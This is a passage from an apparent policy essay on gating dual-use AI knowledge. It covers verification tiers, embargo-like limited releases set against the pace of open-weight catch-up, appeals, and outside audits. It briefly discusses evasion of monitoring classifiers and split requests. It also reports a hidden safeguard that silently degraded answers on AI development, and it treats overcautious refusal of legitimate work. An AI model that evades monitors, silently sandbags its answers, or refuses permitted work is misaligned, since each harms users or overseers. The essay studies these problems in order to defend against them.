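Security professionals respect a Traffic Light Protocol label largely because they want to keep receiving warnings. A member of the public who copies an assistant's answer has no such relationship to lose. The copied text doesn't show where it came from, and a banned user may soon return with a new account.

Labels work better inside a verified organisation, where the AI company can enforce them by contract. A security firm could label a sensitive result for named testers only, and the AI company could suspend the firm if it ignored its labels.

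Vouching fails for a different reason. Members of the Linux distributions list can judge a newcomer because the community is small and its members' work is public. If an AI company let every admitted user vouch for two more, one dishonest user could bring in two accomplices, who could bring in four others. After ten rounds, 2,046 people would owe their access to the first user. The company could cut off the whole chain if it found out, but it would also cut off any honest people in it.

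Vouching on a small scale might still help independent researchers, who have no institution to speak for them. An established scientist could vouch for one or two people a year, risking her own access. This would suit a programme with a few hundred such applicants, though it wouldn't help someone who knows nobody in the field.

### Limited release as an embargo

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April, was in effect an embargo on a whole model. A security researcher and a vendor can agree on when to publish a vulnerability, but this kind of embargo ends when a rival developer chooses to release an equivalent model. The most important rivals are those that publish their models' weights.

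In cybersecurity the delay has recently been about half a year. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight one, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview had scored 165, so by this measure no open-weight model had caught up with it more than six months after Anthropic's limited release. However, some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

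The gap in general ability is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on December 3 and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the people inside a limited release could have a longer head start than his figures suggest.

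Other measurements disagree by several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general gap of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide to how long an embargo will last.

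Defenders also seem to be getting less time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap between open-weight and frontier models in cybersecurity, which it calls preparation time, was six to ten months for most of 2025. For models released up to June 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which are closer to real break-ins but fewer in number.

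Mythos found thousands of flaws in six months, but open-source developers needed far longer to patch most of them. When a comparable open-weight model arrives, it may also be cheaper for attackers to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the closed Claude models it compared, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

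An embargo is harder to justify in biology, because the human immune system can't be patched like software. It could still allow time for other defences. If a company gave a new model to a few biologists in early December 2026 and open-weight models caught up after Raschka's 93 days, they would do so in March 2027, four months before federally funded American laboratories have to buy DNA from suppliers that follow the new screening rules. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind closed models in biology too, but the evidence is weaker than in cybersecurity.

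Companies should therefore decide in advance what will end a limited release. One sensible trigger would be the release of an open-weight model that matches the restricted one on tests run by an outside body. The company wouldn't have to drop every safeguard immediately, since running a large model still takes money and skill. But it would have to explain why a small hospital's security team should keep waiting for abilities that criminals can already download.

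### The 2025 proposal

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed a system that combines tiers, verification and monitoring. His starting point is that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it, and that anything a user types about themselves is easy to invent. The system would work in four steps:

1. The company and outside experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk. They split a large topic, such as handling a dangerous pathogen, into smaller pieces and judge how often each piece serves harmless or harmful work.
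2. They choose a check for each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge needs no check, gene-editing protocols need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, the system works out whether the answer falls into a restricted category.
4. If the user lacks permission, the response depends on how confident the system is. It refuses a clear case and names the check that would unlock the answer. In a doubtful case it can let the model answer, with extra logging and a safety review before the user sees the result.

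Wybitul considers three ways to do the third step. A company could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but it might need dozens. It could use classifiers like those already in service, but a classifier is sometimes weaker than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference. Or it could build one model whose sensitive knowledge sits in separate modules, a design nobody had tested when he proposed it. Using a module would trigger the permission check, and a user who kept the module switched off would lose the knowledge inside it.

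His argument is strongest for people whom assistants already refuse. If the company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, an honest user gains an option and loses nothing. This holds only if the company doesn't change its other rules. Once verification exists, the company may take mistaken refusals less seriously, because the user could have applied for verification, and it may be tempted to refuse more.

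To stop people who split a dangerous request into parts, a system must also restrict some questions that assistants now answer. Wybitul estimates how many conversations this could affect by imagining a badly designed system that demands verification for everything related to pathogens. He searched the topic labels of a million Claude conversations for terms such as "virus" and "genom", and found that 0.85% would be affected. For comparison, he cites a rate of around 0.5% for queries that existing classifiers refuse by mistake. Identity checks cost less than $2 per person.

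That average is much less reassuring for a virologist than for the company, since the 0.85% could include nearly everything she asks. The conversations came from free and Pro accounts, so they leave out many organisations that use the model in other ways. But some of Wybitul's search words, such as "neuro", would match plenty of biology unrelated to pathogens.

The certificates are a bigger problem. Wybitul's example of a restricted question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student might need to know that for an exam, but few students have permission to handle dangerous pathogens, and most biologists who work only with computers don't have it either. A certificate is also imperfect evidence of safety, because the people who hold one may already have the samples and skills that an outside attacker lacks.

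Wybitul acknowledges that some countries have no equivalent certificates, and suggests companies review applicants from those countries individually. He also accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that honest scientists need. For those pieces, the system can only make an attacker obtain credentials, and it can't do even that if the attacker can get the same answers from an open-weight model.

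Companies have since built much of this, but they approve organisations instead of relying on certificates. This is an improvement because a university can vouch for a student or a computational biologist. The idea most worth adopting from the original proposal is to tell users which check is missing when refusing a request. A user who learns that a hospital account would unlock an answer can try to get access through one.

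### Privacy and appeals

Verification links a person's name to everything they ask. A scientist's questions can reveal an unpublished idea, and a security tester's can reveal a client's weak points. Wybitul recommends analysing conversations in ways that protect privacy, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. But if a summary leaves out who asked each question, reviewers can't use it to tell that one person asked all ten parts of a dangerous question.

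A company could store users' identities separately from their questions. One team, or an outside firm, would know who owns each account, and another team would see the questions under a code number. The teams would match a name to its questions only after a serious warning, and would have to record the reason. This reduces the privacy risk, but a determined insider might still identify a famous virologist from her questions alone.

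Scientists whom someone has refused currently have very different options:

| Who refused | What the scientist can do next |
|---|---|
| A journal | Submit the paper to another journal |
| The select agent programme, after an FBI check | Appeal, although all four people who did so in 2024 lost |
| An NIH data committee | Correct the request and try again, with little chance of an appeal |
| The Linux distributions list | Answer objections in a public discussion |
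| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Reapply after seven days |
| A safety classifier | Accept a weaker model's answer, reword the question or apply for verified access |

Reapplying helps a person who forgot a document but does little for someone who thinks the company has misjudged them, because the same company, which may be a competitor, will decide again. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan for pathogen data includes fixed deadlines and a neutral body for appeals, and AI companies could share such a body to keep the cost down. It would need access to the applicant's evidence and the company's reasons, and the power to order a new review.

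People can't appeal against a refusal they don't know about. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic mentioned in a technical document about Fable 5. If someone asked for help with developing advanced language models, the system would "limit effectiveness" without telling them. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less information, but an honest researcher may trust a bad answer and waste weeks on it. Naming the restricted category without revealing exactly what triggered the classifier is a fair compromise.

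### Oversight from outside

Outside oversight of these safeguards has so far included one blunt intervention, the American export controls that interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked the technique that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. An inspector who could set a deadline could often get the same fix without cutting off customers.

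Inspectors could also measure how often a verification programme admits the wrong people, which companies can't easily measure themselves. They could send in fake applicants with forged documents and count how many got through. They could also send honest but unusual applicants, such as a qualified scientist at a new laboratory in a poorer country, and count the refusals. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend that, in technical tests, the people who attack the safeguards be independent of those who built them.

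The inspectors would need some independence from the government too. The US government helps Anthropic choose who gets its least restricted access for security work, so an American agency that inspected those decisions would partly be reviewing its own government's work, as the select agent programme does when it inspects CDC's laboratories.

### Three requests

A system built from the practices that fit would give most answers to anyone and restrict the rest according to the task. It would grant permissions to organisations for particular projects, renew them every year, and let refused applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

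At three in the morning, a doctor at a poison centre asks an AI assistant whether to change the usual treatment for a patient with kidney disease who has taken too much of two medicines. The system classes the task as treatment and, because the centre is registered, gives her the clinical detail immediately. It requests recent test results but not the patient's name. If the classifier mistakes her question for toxin research, a weaker model answers at once and a reviewer reviews the error the next day. An appeal would not help her, so the company has to find such mistakes in its own records and correct them. She still checks the answer against the poisons database, because a confident mistake could do more harm than a refusal.

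A virologist wants help studying how one family of viruses escapes antibodies, which could lead to a better vaccine. Her university has registered, and its responsible person submits a short project description with the biosafety committee's approval. A specialist at the AI company reads it, and within two weeks she can ask about her own data and the published research on that family. Three months later, she starts asking about a different trait in another virus. The system withholds detailed answers and requires an amendment. The responsible person explains that a collaborator has joined the project, and the specialist approves the change in two days.

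If the new experiment had risked one of the outcomes in the 2026 federal policy, the university's committee would have had to consider it first. The company shouldn't grant permission that the committee might refuse. If the specialist turned down the amendment, the virologist could appeal to the outside body, although some answers would remain unavailable even to her. This process couldn't rule out that she was planning something terrible, but the records would at least show what she had asked for, and her colleagues would know about the project.

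A hospital has hired a twelve-person firm to try to break into its network. A penetration tester at the firm can use an AI assistant to read code and sort alerts without special permission. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer security-related interventions per session, which would help him with those tasks. To confirm that an attack works, he needs his firm's verified account. The firm uploads a contract that lists the systems to be tested and the dates, and the AI company confirms it with the hospital.

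The hospital can confirm the tester's purpose more directly than anyone can confirm the virologist's, because it has agreed to the attack. The company can therefore limit his permission to the hospital's systems and end it when his contract ends. If somebody steals his login and points the model at a bank, it should be easy to notice that the bank isn't covered. If he finds a flaw in an open-source program that thousands of others also use, he reports it privately to the developers, under the usual deadline.

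A refusal would affect him less than it would have a year earlier, because he could use an open-weight model about half a year behind the best closed ones. The hospital would then get a somewhat weaker test. Criminals can use the same model without asking anyone, so refusing a small firm with a genuine contract would leave the hospital less prepared for an attack.
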